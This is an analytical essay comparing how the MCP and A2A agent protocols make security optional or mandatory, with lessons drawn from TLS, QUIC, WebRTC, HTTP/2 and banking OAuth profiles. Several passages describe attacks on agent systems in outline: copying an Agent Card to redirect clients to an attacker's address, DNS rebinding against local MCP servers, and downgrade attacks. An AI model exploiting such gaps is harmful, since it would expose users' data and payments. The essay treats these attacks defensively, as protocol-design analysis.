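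The rule for PKCE is stricter. If an authorization server's published details do not show support for PKCE, an MCP client MUST refuse to proceed. A server without PKCE therefore cannot work with conforming MCP clients, while one that omits the issuer still can for now. The maintainers expect to change the SHOULD for the issuer to a MUST. When they announced the release candidate for the July version, they wrote that future clients would have to reject responses without an issuer, and they advised operators to start sending it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

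The July release also prohibited clients from reusing one authorization server's credentials with another, and deprecated dynamic client registration. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the issuer check and the credential rule as minor changes. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, finds no fundamentally new ideas in the release's authorization changes, which apply established OAuth practice to clients that deal with many servers. The changes made authorization safer for products that use it, but products could still omit authorization.

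### What the word OPTIONAL does to the other rules

Supporting authorization is OPTIONAL in MCP. A product that supports it over HTTP SHOULD follow MCP's method. The MUSTs about tokens, PKCE and issuers apply only to products that follow that method, so a server that never asks for a token doesn't have to check a token's audience.

Waxell's *MCP Server Authentication* (2026), from a company that sells controls for AI agents, concludes that a remote server that requires no authentication is conforming rather than misconfigured. That is correct under the authorization rules, but the rules for HTTP connections in the Model Context Protocol (2026) go somewhat further, because servers SHOULD "implement proper authentication for all connections". A SHOULD lets an operator skip authentication for a valid reason, which the operator of a public weather server might have. But the operator does not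 have to state the reason, so a client cannot tell a deliberate choice from an oversight.

### Local and remote connections

MCP products that connect through standard input and output, known as stdio, SHOULD NOT follow the OAuth method. The AI application starts the server as another program on the same computer, and the two exchange messages through the input and output channels that the operating system gives every program. The server has no network address for a stranger to contact, and it normally runs under the account of the user who started the application, so asking that user to sign in again would add little. If the server needs a password or key for an outside service, it reads it from its environment, a set of values that a program receives when it starts.

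A local server can also use HTTP, which exposes it to web pages in the user's browser. In a DNS rebinding attack, a malicious website gets around the browser's separation between sites and sends requests to a server on the visitor's computer. MCP servers that use HTTP therefore MUST check the Origin header, in which a browser identifies the site a request came from. When they run locally, they SHOULD accept connections only from the same computer.

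The Go development kit for MCP servers left its protection against DNS rebinding off by default. According to a security advisory listed by Mondoo, a malicious website could have used the tools of a local HTTP server if that server also ran without authentication. Servers that used stdio were safe. The kit's developers have since switched the protection on by default for local servers. MCP requires a check against DNS rebinding but only recommends authentication, which would have been the second safeguard.

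### Signing the Agent Card

In A2A, a client usually learns about a remote agent from its Agent Card, before it has any reason to trust the agent. AG2's documentation calls the card the client's "only source of truth" about the agent. Ghumare cites an attack called shadowing, described by the security company Palo Alto Networks, in which an attacker copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address. A client that doesn't verify the card could then connect to the attacker's address.

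Under version 1.0 of the A2A specification, a publisher MAY sign the card, and a client SHOULD verify at least one signature before trusting it. The signing procedure consists mostly of MUSTs. The publisher puts the card into a canonical form, with its fields in a fixed order and without unnecessary spaces. It then signs that text with its private key and attaches the signature and a key identifier to the card. The client removes the signature, puts the rest of the card into the same canonical form, and checks the signature against the publisher's public key. If anyone has changed the address or an authentication requirement, the check fails.

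A2A version 0.3, from July 2025, already had a field for agent card signatures. Version 1.0, which became final in about March 2026, added the exact procedure for producing and checking the signatures. Two programs can write the same card with different spacing or order, so without a common form, a signature over one text would not match the other, and a client might reject an unaltered card.

Because signing is a MAY for publishers and verification is a SHOULD for clients, a client trying to verify a card may find no signature to check, and the specification contains no instruction to reject the card. Software can be stricter. According to Ghumare, a client built with A2A's Python development kit gets an error for an unsigned card if verification is switched on, so it fails closed unless its developer decides otherwise.

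### How A2A handles authentication and encryption

An agent's card might require an OAuth token or mutual TLS, in which both client and server present certificates. The card itself must not contain credentials, and the client gets them by some means outside A2A. As Red Hat (2025) explains, A2A treats agents like ordinary business applications, so credentials travel in the HTTP headers of each request and not in the messages agents exchange.

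Under the A2A specification, the server MUST authenticate every incoming request according to "its declared authentication requirements". This wording is much firmer than MCP's OPTIONAL, but an agent's operator sets those requirements and can set them low. One of the specification's sample cards, for a research assistant, declares no authentication, though the card's purpose is to illustrate optional extensions. A2A also requires the server to check what each caller may do, but again leaves the policy to the operator.

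Encryption is one of A2A's clearest requirements. Production deployments MUST use HTTPS or another connection protected by TLS. The details around it are recommendations:

- Clients SHOULD verify the server's TLS certificate. A client that does not might set up an encrypted connection with an impostor.
- Products SHOULD use a modern configuration, preferably TLS 1.3 or later.
- Products SHOULD disable SSL 3.0, TLS 1.0 and TLS 1.1. An A2A product could therefore keep SSL 3.0, the version that made POODLE possible, without breaking a MUST.

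MCP's explicit rule on encryption is narrower and applies to authorization servers, whose addresses MUST all use HTTPS. Products that support authorization must also follow OAuth 2.1's rules for secure communication.

Version 1.0 of A2A also changed the OAuth methods that an agent can declare. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* reports that this version removed the older implicit and password flows. *A2A agent card*, from the website-testing company Lumar, explains that these flows can expose the access token or the user's password, but describes them as deprecated instead of removed. Version 1.0 added a method for devices on which it is hard to sign in, and a field in which an agent can state that it requires PKCE. MCP requires every client that uses authorization to use PKCE, regardless of the server. Agents that have moved to A2A version 1.0 have fewer weak choices without the two old flows,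 but the main development kits also include a compatibility mode for version 0.3.

### Booking a flight

A user asks an assistant to book a flight from San Francisco to New York. The assistant uses A2A to delegate the task to another company's AI travel agent, which uses MCP to reach an airline's reservation server.

The assistant fetches the travel agent's card from a standard address on the travel company's website. If the card has a signature, the assistant can verify it and then decide whether to trust the company behind the key. If the card is unsigned, the assistant can look for another agent or accept the risk. Suppose it accepts the card, which requires an OAuth token. The user signs in with the travel company and approves the assistant's access, and the assistant receives a token.

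The assistant now sends a message asking for a flight, with the token in its header. The travel agent checks the token and creates a task with an identifier. In the A2A specification's version of this example, the message doesn't include the route, so the agent marks the task as needing input and asks for the departure city and destination. The assistant replies with the cities and the task's identifier, so the travel agent can match the reply to the task.

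To find a seat, the travel agent connects to the airline's MCP server. If the airline uses MCP authorization, the travel agent needs a second token, from the airline's authorization server. It cannot use the one the assistant sent, because the intended audience of that token is the travel agent. The airline can also limit what the second token permits. If the travel agent has permission only to search for flights and tries to book one, the airline's server SHOULD refuse with an error that lists the extra permission needed. The travel agent's client can then request that permission from the authorization server. If the airline's server then charges a card through a payment company, it needs a third token for that service.

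The travel agent may also pause the task to ask for approval before it pays. Once the airline confirms the booking, the travel agent attaches the confirmation to the task. The assistant can ask for the task's status, keep a connection open for updates, or give the travel agent a web address for notifications. With notifications, the travel agent contacts the assistant instead of the other way around. The travel agent MUST include the credentials the assistant gave it for this purpose, and the assistant MUST check them. Otherwise, anyone who discovered the address could send a false confirmation.

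The table shows the requirement level at each step. In the MCP column, "if used" marks rules that apply only when the airline's server uses MCP authorization.

| Step | A2A: assistant and travel agent | MCP: travel agent and airline |
|---|---|---|
| Find the other party | Agent MUST publish a card and MAY sign it. Client SHOULD verify a signature before trusting the card. | Server MUST offer a call that lists its versions and capabilities. Client MAY use it. |
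| Encrypt the connection | Production systems MUST encrypt. Client SHOULD verify the server's certificate. | If used: authorization server MUST use HTTPS. |
| Decide whether to authenticate | Server MUST authenticate each request according to the requirements it declares. | Authorization is OPTIONAL. Server SHOULD authenticate all connections. |
| Obtain a token | Happens outside the protocol. | If used: client MUST use PKCE and name the intended server. Authorization server SHOULD send its issuer, and client MUST check it if present. |
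| Request the booking | Server MUST check that the caller may perform the operation. The operator sets the policy. | If used: client MUST send the token with every request. Server MUST check its audience and MUST NOT pass it on. |
| Receive the result | Server MUST show a task only to clients with access to it. Notifications MUST carry credentials and SHOULD use HTTPS. | If used: server MUST keep data from unauthorised parties. |

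In the weakest setup the specifications allow, the travel agent could publish an unsigned card that declares no authentication, and the airline's server could require no token. A real airline would be unlikely to run its reservations this way because it has its own interests to protect, but the protocol would allow it. Another pair of companies could sign and verify cards, check certificates and use narrow tokens at every step. Both pairs could truthfully say their products conform, so a customer who wants to know which protections a product has must ask about each one.

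## The case for making protections mandatory

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body that took over SSL and renamed it TLS, has debated optional security since the 1990s. Its members first decided that every standard protocol must include strong security. They later designed several protocols that cannot run without it. Some researchers now argue for similar requirements in agent protocols.

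### The Danvers doctrine

In April 1995, while US export rules were still in force, the IETF's steering group asked a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, whether IETF standards should support export-grade cryptography. *Strong Security Requirements for Internet Engineering Task Force Standard Protocols* (Schiller, 2002) records an "overwhelming consensus" for the best security available, regardless of national policies. IETF members called this the Danvers doctrine and later extended it to mean that all their protocols should operate securely. *Report of the IAB Security Architecture Workshop* (Bellovin, 1998) reports that a 1997 workshop similarly concluded that security was not optional and that designers had to include it from the beginning.

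Some designers objected that their protocols would run only in protected environments, such as a company network with no internet connection. Schiller replied that it is "very hard to predict how a protocol will be used". Protocols meant for closed networks kept ending up on the internet, and by then it was too late to fix their security. MCP also moved from a single computer to the internet, and its designers added authorization rules four months after the first release.

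The doctrine makes security mandatory to implement, but not to use. Schiller considered it "completely reasonable" for users to switch security off inside a secure network, where it might only slow things down. By users he meant anyone who deploys the technology, including a whole company. The feature had to be in the product so that they could switch it on when they needed it. Not every protocol needed every protection. In a system that controls a building's heating vents, the commands don't need to be secret, but the vents should reject commands from an intruder.

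MCP falls short of even this standard, because a server does not have to contain any authorization code. A2A goes beyond the standard on encryption, which production systems must use, but falls short on Agent Cards, because publishers do not have to support signing them.

### What TLS 1.3 removed

A TLS 1.2 client lists its cryptographic methods in order of preference, which gives little protection if an attacker can edit the list. TLS 1.3, published by the IETF in 2018, removed many of the weak methods. *A Detailed Look at RFC 8446 (a.k.a. TLS 1.3)*, Sullivan's article for Cloudflare, explains most of the reasons.

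| Removed from TLS 1.3 | Reason |
|---|---|
| RSA key exchange | An attacker could record traffic and decrypt it years later with a stolen server key. Developers also kept getting it wrong: a variant of Bleichenbacher's 1998 attack still worked against major websites in 2017. |
| Diffie-Hellman numbers of the server's own choosing | Some products chose numbers that were too small or lacked the right mathematical properties. |
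| CBC, a way of encrypting data in blocks | TLS combined it with the check for tampering in the wrong order, which led to a series of padding attacks. |
| RC4, an older cipher | In 2013 researchers found patterns in its output that could help an attacker decrypt messages. |
| Compression | Several attacks on TLS 1.2 exploited it. |

In *The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3*, Rescorla also lists Diffie-Hellman with long-term keys and the old signature algorithm DSA among the deletions. The remaining ciphers all encrypt data and detect changes to it in a single operation.

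Sullivan argues that "giving too many options leads to the wrong option being chosen". Fewer options also made TLS faster, because a client can now guess which key exchange the server will accept and send its half in the first message. This cuts the handshake from two round trips to one. But TLS also lost RSA key exchange, which financial companies had lobbied to keep so that they could decrypt and inspect their own traffic.

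The designers still left some choices. They kept several sets of Diffie-Hellman numbers, because a protocol with only one would be hard to update if researchers broke it. They also added an option with weaker protection, which lets a returning client send data in its first message. An attacker can replay this data, so *Using TLS to Secure QUIC* (Thomson and Turner) warns against using the option for instructions that could do harm if repeated, which would include an agent's purchase order.

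A method removed from TLS 1.3 can remain in products that also support TLS 1.2. The IETF's revised specification, *RFC 9846* (2026), prohibits negotiating TLS 1.0 and 1.1 but still allows TLS 1.2.

### Mandatory encryption in QUIC and WebRTC

The IETF's standard for QUIC (Thomson and Turner) closes that gap. It forbids clients to offer any TLS version older than 1.3 and requires both ends to terminate the connection if a badly configured product negotiates an older version anyway. *Secure*, in HTTP/3 explained, notes that QUIC has no clear-text version. Application data is always encrypted, but a few packets at the start of a connection are less protected. According to *Demystifying QUIC from the Specifications* (2025), the packets that negotiate the version have no protection, and the first handshake packets are protected only against changes.

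WebRTC, the standard for audio and video calls in web browsers, also makes encryption mandatory to use. *WebRTC Sec. Arch* (Rescorla, 2021) prohibits unencrypted audio and video, as well as null ciphers, which go through the steps of encryption without hiding anything. RTP, the general framework that carries WebRTC's media, does not have this rule. The IETF's *Securing the RTP Framework* (2014) explains why RTP does not mandate a single security solution.

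One proposal would have required every WebRTC client to support unencrypted media for compatibility with existing equipment. At a meeting in March 2012, the working group instead reached "overwhelming consensus" on encryption. Shpount (2012), in *Consensus call regarding media security*, was willing to make encryption mandatory to implement but not to use. He argued that extra requirements "will stifle innovation" and that encryption achieves little unless callers must also verify each other's identity. But he opposed letting negotiation turn an encrypted call into an unencrypted one unless the application had specifically allowed it. In April the chairs confirmed the consensus and noted that a null cipher was still "strongly desired". Rescorla (2012) quotes their message in his reply, *Consensus call regarding media security*.

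Shpount had a point about identity. WebRTC includes a way for callers to verify each other, but by 2021 few products had adopted it, and Rescorla wrote that the working group had been too optimistic. Rescorla's earlier draft, *WebRTC Sec. Arch* (2018), acknowledges that without independent verification, the server that sets up a call could put itself between the callers. Mandatory encryption therefore protects a call from eavesdroppers on the network, but not necessarily from the company that runs the service.

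The same draft required products to support version 1.0 of DTLS, the variant of TLS that sets up the keys for a call. The final standard kept encryption mandatory but raised the required version to 1.2, which some products did not yet support.

### Proposals for agent protocols

Lotfi and colleagues object that A2A makes critical security controls only a SHOULD or a MAY. Their main example is the signature on the Agent Card, the only way A2A provides to verify an agent's identity at discovery. They consider this especially risky because a client cannot see what a remote agent does with a task. However, the eleven vulnerabilities they report remain even when every party follows every recommendation and turns on every optional safeguard. Changing A2A's existing SHOULDs and MAYs to MUSTs would therefore fix none of them, and new rules would be needed.

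Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InterSAGE*, propose such rules. They argue that existing agent protocols deal mainly with communication, when security should be the "foundational design center". Their design has four layers:

- **Identity.** A signed card ties an agent to its developer, code, operator and place of deployment.
- **Discovery.** Each skill or tool that the agent advertises comes with a signed credential. In A2A, the agent simply declares its skills.
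- **Trust negotiation.** Two agents authenticate each other, and signed limits determine what each may do.
- **Accountability.** The agent signs a record of its actions that nobody can later alter unnoticed.

The signed limits can only become narrower. The operator can permit only actions that the developer permits, and the running agent can take only actions that the operator permits. If the developer permits searching, booking and refunds, and the operator permits only searching and booking, no later policy change can restore refunds. Zou and colleagues contrast this with systems that check a policy while the agent runs, where a configuration mistake could silently give the agent more power.

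InterSAGE is still a proposal, and Zou and colleagues leave the proofs, performance tests and deployment to later work. They designed it to work alongside MCP and A2A, neither of which requires it, so developers can still leave the whole system out of their products.

*MCPS* (Sharif, 2026) takes a more gradual approach, offering strong protection without requiring it. The draft, which expired in September 2026, adds signatures to MCP messages and tool descriptions and defines five levels of trust, from no verification to full mutual authentication. A server that declares a minimum level must reject clients below it, but declaring one is only a SHOULD, and products without MCPS continue to work as before.

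### Attackers choose the weakest option

An attacker who controls a negotiation may be able to make two programs use the weakest mode they share. If a server supports one mode that costs $10 million to break and another that costs $100, its users may have only $100 worth of protection against such an attacker. The server could help them by removing the $100 mode, but not by adding an even stronger one.

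In agent protocols, for example, a signature on an Agent Card protects a client from a forged address only if the client refuses cards without a valid signature. The case for mandatory protections is weaker if designers can stop attackers from tampering with the negotiation, as TLS 1.3 tries to do by having the server sign the whole handshake.

It also fits safety constraints less well. Cryptographers can roughly rank ciphers by strength, but whether a $50 spending cap is better than human approval for every purchase depends on the task. A protocol could require every purchasing agent to have some limit, but its designers could hardly choose the right one for every user.

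### Each option adds combinations to test

A product with n independent on/off options has 2^n possible configurations. With ten options there are 1,024, and two such products have about a million possible pairings. Making one option mandatory in both products halves the number of each product's configurations and cuts the number of pairings to a quarter.

In older versions of TLS, every new cipher required a new set of ciphersuites. Sullivan calls the result a "combinatorial explosion". TLS 1.3 chooses the cipher, key exchange and signature separately. With five ciphers, four key exchanges and three signature methods, this reduces the number of names a standard needs from 60 to 12.

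Agent protocols also allow many configurations, since products can differ in their versions, extensions, authentication and use of signatures. But the comparison with TLS 1.3 is limited because its designers reduced complexity mostly by deleting old methods, while a new safety requirement adds code to products that lacked the feature. A mandatory spending cap would remove the configurations without a cap, but developers would still have to write and test the cap.

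### The restrained party can decline

A web shop and its customer usually both want encryption, because both lose if someone steals a card number. But they may disagree about limits on what an agent can do. A customer may want to approve every purchase, while the seller makes more money if the customer's agent can buy without asking. The seller therefore has a reason to make its software reject agents that need approval, if the protocol allows it.

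WebRTC had a milder version of this problem. According to Rescorla's 2018 draft, a malicious service that connects a call can remove the callers' proofs of identity, though it cannot forge them. It cannot remove the encryption, because browsers will not send the call without it.

This argument is stronger for agents than it was for encryption, but not every party restrained by a protection will necessarily refuse it. A bank may accept strict limits because its customers or regulators expect them. A mandate also works best when the other side can tell whether a party has complied. A seller that would refuse an optional approval step might, if the step were mandatory, report an approval that never happened.

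### Vendors compete on ease of connection

Suppose 30% of agents sign their cards. A client that requires signatures can work with only those agents, while a competitor that accepts unsigned cards can work with all of them. Publishers have little reason to start signing, because most clients accept unsigned cards anyway. A requirement that takes effect for everyone on the same date could break this cycle, since no vendor would lose customers by being the first to require signatures.

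The earlier history supports this argument. Browser makers, mail operators and MCP's designers all accepted weaker protection to stay compatible with other products. Sharif cites a scan of 518 MCP servers in production, 41% of which had no authentication. That is consistent with vendors putting ease of connection first, although some servers may have offered only public information.

However, a mandate in one protocol cannot stop developers from choosing another. If MCP required much more than a rival did, some developers might switch. TLS 1.3 was faster than earlier versions, which gave vendors a commercial reason to adopt its stricter rules. Human approval and spending caps usually make an agent slower or less capable, so vendors have less commercial reason to adopt them.

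### Agents have nobody to warn

Many internet protocols rely on a person as the last safeguard. If a network blocks QUIC, an application can fall back to TLS over an older transport protocol. The IETF's *Applicability of the QUIC Transport Protocol* advises that if this also fails, the application should abort the connection and tell the user that secure communication is unavailable. An agent that books travel overnight may have no user available to tell. It can stop, or it can continue without the protection and log a warning that someone may read only after the agent has paid.

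Zou and colleagues point out that OAuth assumes a human user grants an application access to a service. When one agent contacts another, both parties are software, and each needs to authenticate the other.

Human attention was never a very reliable safeguard. WebRTC requires an inspection screen that shows how a call is protected, but Rescorla's draft describes such checks as "not suitable for general use" because they depend on motivated users. Software can apply the same check to every connection. Agents therefore have good reason to fail closed when no person is present, but a company could set that rule in its own software without waiting for the protocol to change.

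### Bad implementations

One objection is that a mandatory feature can still be badly implemented. Sullivan attributes Heartbleed and other well-known TLS bugs mostly to a lack of testing, and the TLS variant of POODLE exploited products that skipped a required check. Products can also ignore a requirement, as many did with IPsec, an encryption standard that was once mandatory in IPv6.

A careful developer can fix a bug in a program but cannot fix a flaw in the protocol while still following it. The IETF's *Security Mechanisms for the Internet* (2003) states that even a perfectly written product cannot remove a weakness in the protocol itself. Logjam exploited such a weakness. Lotfi and colleagues argue that testing individual products cannot reveal a gap that every conforming product inherits from the specification.

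A mandate also makes bad implementations easier to identify. MCP requires servers that use HTTP to guard against DNS rebinding, so a development kit that left the guard off had a defect, and its developers changed the default. A2A doesn't require publishers to sign their agent cards, so a tester can't report an unsigned card as a violation.

When an implementation violates a mandate, the other side can sometimes catch the mistake immediately. A QUIC client with a badly configured TLS library may try to use an old version of TLS, but a correctly written server will end the connection. If a spending cap runs entirely inside the agent, however, the seller sees only a valid order, and a bug in the cap may go unnoticed until the bill arrives.

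## The case for options, and the case for enforcing safety outside the protocol

Some people argue that a protocol needs options because its designers cannot foresee which methods will fail or where people will use it. Others want strict protections but would rather have browser makers, security teams, buyers or regulators impose them, since a standard has little power over the products companies build. Both arguments came up in the debate over HTTP/2, the version of the web's main protocol that the IETF published in 2015.

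### Replacing an algorithm that fails

Cryptographic algorithms become weaker as computers get faster and researchers find better attacks. If a protocol has only one cipher and someone breaks it, users lose their protection until designers agree on a replacement and developers distribute it. Algorithm agility is the ability to change algorithms without replacing the protocol.

*Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (Housley, 2015) gives the IETF's advice on algorithm agility. A protocol usually names at least one algorithm that every product must contain, so that any two products have one in common. Housley wants protocols to be able to migrate from one set of these mandatory algorithms to another.

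Suppose every product must support algorithm A, and researchers find a weakness in it. Developers add a stronger algorithm, B, as an option. Products that have B use it with each other and keep A for older products. Once nearly every product has B, the protocol's designers can make B mandatory and prohibit A. This overlap keeps the first company to switch from losing contact with everyone else, but it also makes downgrade attacks possible.

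TLS 1.3 has already benefited from agility. A large enough quantum computer could break Diffie-Hellman, and by 2024 browser makers and large websites had begun to use a key exchange designed to resist that attack. They could add it as another choice without a new version of TLS.

Agility is a good reason to allow several methods of protection, but not to make protection optional. A protocol can require encryption on every connection and still let the two sides choose the cipher. Similarly, the signature on an A2A Agent Card includes the name of its algorithm, so publishers could change algorithms even if A2A required a signature on every card.

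### Some encryption when the alternative is none

*Opportunistic Security* (Dukhovni, 2014) describes a policy for cases where strict rules are impractical. A program treats plain text as the baseline and uses as much protection as the other side supports, encrypting even when it cannot authenticate the other side. A plain-text connection therefore does not count as a failure. Dukhovni wanted to remove barriers to the widespread use of encryption.

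Suppose a mail server sends messages to 100 others, of which 60 support encryption. If it requires encryption, it cannot deliver to the other 40. If it never encrypts, it reaches all 100, but anyone on the network path can read the mail. If it encrypts whenever the receiving server supports it (opportunistic encryption), it reaches all 100 and protects 60 of the connections from people who only listen. An attacker who can alter messages may still be able to strip the encryption from those 60.

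Whether this reasoning suits agents depends on what they would do without the protection. Mail operators would send most of their mail in plain text if they couldn't encrypt it, so some encryption is a gain. But an agent that cannot get approval for a payment can usually wait. If it falls back to paying without approval, it makes a payment that a stricter rule would have prevented.

### Local programs and company networks

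The Model Context Protocol (MCP) exempts local servers from its OAuth method because a rule written for the open internet can be pointless elsewhere. For connection methods other than HTTP and stdio, its authorization rules require only that developers follow established security practice for the method they use.

Companies may also have login systems that do not fit a protocol's preferred design. *MCP's Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) quotes an MCP collaborator who called an OAuth-based server "a bit too heavy" and expected enterprises to struggle with the extra layer. The blog post mainly criticizes MCP's firm ban on passing a client's token through to another service. Sixteen developers supported a proposal to let clients pass tokens directly, but according to the post, nothing came of it. The ban has a good reason, which is to prevent the confused deputy problem, but it also rules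 out an arrangement that some companies consider safe on their own networks.

The usual reply, which Schiller makes, is that protocols spread beyond the settings their designers had in mind. The US National Security Agency gives an example involving MCP in its May 2026 guidance. A developer might set up an unrestricted server for weather information, and someone might later use it to process sensitive data about people or property at the same location, without anyone having decided that this data needed no protection.

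### Why the maintainers keep features optional

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) want a small required core. They describe it as providing "minimal required functionality", with clients and servers negotiating anything else so that each can develop separately. Before the July 2026 release, the core included more features, and the Agentic AI Foundation points out that developers had to understand and maintain functions they might not need.

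*Extensions* (Alexander, 2025) proposed the framework that MCP now uses for optional features. It lets developers try new functions without forcing every product to adopt them. In *Understanding MCP Extensions* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the maintainers also treat extensions as trials that could later become part of the specification if they gain adoption. They encourage developers to support official and recommended extensions when possible, but all extensions are optional.

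The maintainers do not like choice for its own sake. Model Context Protocol's *Design Principles* includes "Convergence over choice", the principle that MCP should have one way to solve each problem. The Lossless Group's digest of these principles includes a warning that removing something from a protocol as widely used as MCP is "nearly impossible". The long survival of SSL 2.0 suggests that the maintainers are right to be cautious about additions.

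These are sensible reasons for keeping an interactive display or a progress report out of the core, but they are weaker for protections. Under the Model Context Protocol's rules for extensions, a development kit that includes an extension MUST disable it by default, and a product can conform without supporting it. A spending cap added as an extension would therefore be off by default in every kit that included it.

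The digest also lists a principle against adding permanent features to make up for temporary limitations of AI models. Someone could use it to argue against mandatory human approval, because better models will need less supervision. But a more capable model can also do more damage through mistakes or misuse, so the need for a limit may not be temporary.

A2A's designers wanted to reuse existing web standards and to fit the security practices companies already have. For example, a company that finds its partners' agents through a private directory may see little use in signed Agent Cards, because it has already decided whom to trust by other means. An agent that finds agents it doesn't know on the open internet has no such directory to rely on.

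### Losing users to a laxer standard

A strict standard protects only the people who adopt it. In 2018 ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant of TLS 1.3 for companies that had relied on RSA key exchange to inspect their own traffic. In this variant, first called eTLS, a server reuses the same Diffie-Hellman key so that its owner can decrypt recorded connections. The variant did not displace TLS 1.3, but it gave companies a published standard for the kind of decryption the IETF had tried to end.

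An agent protocol could face the same problem, because a company that finds a new requirement too costly can stay on an old version or write its own connector. The IETF's HTTP working group worried about this when it considered making encryption mandatory.

### HTTP/2: optional in the standard, required by browsers

Browsers request web pages over HTTP, either in plain text or encrypted with TLS, as HTTPS. HTTP/2 grew out of SPDY, a faster protocol by Mike Belshe and Roberto Peon of Google. SPDY products always used TLS, partly because network equipment often interfered with unfamiliar plain-text messages but could not read encrypted ones. In minutes published by the IETF, Google's Adam Langley recalled that only 67% of people could connect by asking an ordinary HTTP connection to upgrade.

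Mark Nottingham chaired the working group that turned SPDY into HTTP/2. Some members had uses for the protocol that they felt did not need encryption. Nottingham (2014) recalls in *Strengthening HTTP* that the group tacitly agreed to support both encrypted and unencrypted forms and let developers decide which to build.

After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of government surveillance of the internet in 2013, the question of whether to require encryption became urgent. At a meeting in Berlin that summer, members strongly supported trying to encrypt more web traffic. Eliot Lear of the network-equipment company Cisco opposed making encryption mandatory. He argued that thousands of small devices had no simple way to obtain and renew certificates, and that frequent certificate warnings would teach users to ignore them. He also thought that the IETF's earlier attempt to require IPsec in IPv6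 might have slowed the adoption of IPv6. Nottingham (2013) replied that the standard might not need a MUST requiring encryption, and that giving clients more power to choose when to encrypt would "create a market".

The group met again in Vancouver in November. Chrome and Firefox developers had no interest in plain-text HTTP/2, while Rob Trace said that Microsoft did. Roy Fielding doubted that the group could require encryption everywhere, given all the places where people run HTTP servers. IETF groups often gauge opinion by asking people to hum, and at the end of the session members hummed for each option they could not live with. HTTP Working Group's *HTTPbis Working Group Minutes* gives only rough strengths:

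| Option | Humming against it |
|---|---|
| Don't know yet | Strong |
| Do nothing and hope that more sites adopt HTTPS | Strong |
| Encrypt when possible, without checking the server's identity | Less strong |
| Encrypt when possible, check the server's identity and guard against downgrades | Weakest |
| Require a secure connection, at least for web browsing | Weaker |

A week later, Nottingham (2013) recommended using HTTP/2 only with HTTPS on the open web. He argued that opportunistic encryption could be added later if too few sites adopted HTTPS, but that it might be impossible to start with opportunistic encryption and require HTTPS later. The plan required no change to the draft standard, because the draft did not oblige browsers to support the plain-text form. In December, Nottingham (2013) added that the group's charter covered the protocol "on the wire" but not browser behaviour.

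Nottingham's January 2014 essay gives the fullest defence of this approach. Nottingham considered the choice political, because mandatory encryption would shut out companies that already handled web traffic, such as network operators and makers of corporate firewalls. He argued that the IETF could not stop employers from monitoring staff or governments from watching citizens. If it tried, people might stay on HTTP/1.1, develop rival protocols or undermine the existing ones in more harmful ways. He thought the standard should let users, websites and networks contest the matter, with browser makers acting on their own behalf.

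According to the HTTP Working Group's *HTTPbis Working Group Interim Meeting Minutes* (2014), the group settled the question in Zurich later that month by deciding that HTTP/2 could carry ordinary web addresses both in plain text and over TLS. Jeff Pinner still wanted HTTP/2 to run only over TLS, and William Chan of the Chrome team would have agreed if the idea had any chance of success. Peon thought the wording hardly mattered, because "it's what clients implement" that counts. Chan answered that the wording might affect what they implemented.

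Stenberg (2015), in *TLS in HTTP/2*, lists the objections that had kept a mandate out of the standard, roughly in order of importance:

1. Schools, companies and others wanted to inspect traffic, or to store copies of pages close to users on slow links.
2. Small devices might lack the computing power for TLS or be hard to supply with certificates.
3. Certificates cost money.
4. Browsers trusted several hundred certificate authorities, any of which could make a mistake.

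Stenberg thought the cost argument was already weakening, since some authorities gave certificates away. The certificate system had flaws, but Stenberg saw no sense in sending everything in plain text until someone designed a better one.

Browser makers then did as they had said, and Stenberg's guide *http2 explained* reports that no major browser supports HTTP/2 without TLS. Microsoft had planned to support it in plain text but never did. A website that wanted the faster protocol therefore had to offer HTTPS. Firefox also experimented with opportunistic encryption for `http://` addresses. Chan had opposed this in Zurich, fearing that it would discourage sites from adopting HTTPS, but admitted that this fear, "just like the claims of benefit", had no data behind it. *Opportunistic Security for HTTP/2* (Nottingham and Thomson, 2017) specified the method as an experiment and warned that it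 was vulnerable to active attacks. The IETF now classes the document as historic.

### What each side can claim from HTTP/2

Supporters of options can say that the group finished its work without driving anyone away. People who needed plain text, for example between servers in one data centre, could still use it. The group also agreed on strict rules for the encrypted form. HTTP/2 over TLS requires TLS 1.2 or later and forbids TLS compression, which was stricter than most clients had been with HTTP/1.1. If the members had spent another year arguing over whether to require encryption, they might have had less time to agree on these rules.

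The case for enforcement outside the standard is even stronger, because browser makers achieved on the open web what the working group could not. They did not need everyone's consent, and they offered site owners faster page loads through HTTP/2 in return.

But supporters of mandates can answer that the browsers' policy was effectively a mandate. It worked because it left websites no weaker form of HTTP/2 to choose, and the companies that imposed it had no obligation to hear website owners' objections. In January 2015, Constantine Murenin asked the IETF to delay HTTP/2 for the sake of hobbyists. Tarreau (2015) replied that the protocol did support plain http:// addresses and that "two browsers decided" not to, so Murenin was complaining to a body that had not made the decision.

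Makers of AI applications could try something similar. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* lists ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and Visual Studio Code among the products that use MCP. If these products refused to connect to remote servers that lack authorization, most public servers would probably add it. The products would need an exception for servers that offer only public information.

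This would be harder to achieve than the browsers' policy. Many companies build their own agents with free development kits, and they can ignore what the large applications do. An assistant also cannot check a remote agent's spending cap the way a browser checks encryption. Client makers have the most control over limits on their own agents. For example, an application can ask its user before every payment without needing the other side to agree.

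### Profiles: how banks use OAuth

A profile is a stricter subset of a standard for one field of use. OAuth, the framework behind MCP authorization, leaves many choices open because it has to suit everything from photo printing to banking. The OpenID Foundation, an industry standards body, publishes an OAuth profile called FAPI for services where a mistake could be expensive. The name originally stood for Financial-grade API. An API is an interface that lets one program use another.

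FAPI 2.0 turns several of OAuth's options into requirements. A comparison with MCP's July 2026 rules shows what a profile can add:

| Choice | MCP, when a server uses its authorization | FAPI 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| PKCE | Required | Required |
| Issuer identifier in the authorization response | Recommended for the server | Required |
| Clients that cannot keep a secret, such as many desktop programs | Allowed | Not allowed |
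| Stolen access token | May work for whoever holds it | Useless without a key that the client holds |
| Details of the authorization request | Usually travel through the user's browser | Client sends them directly to the authorization server first |

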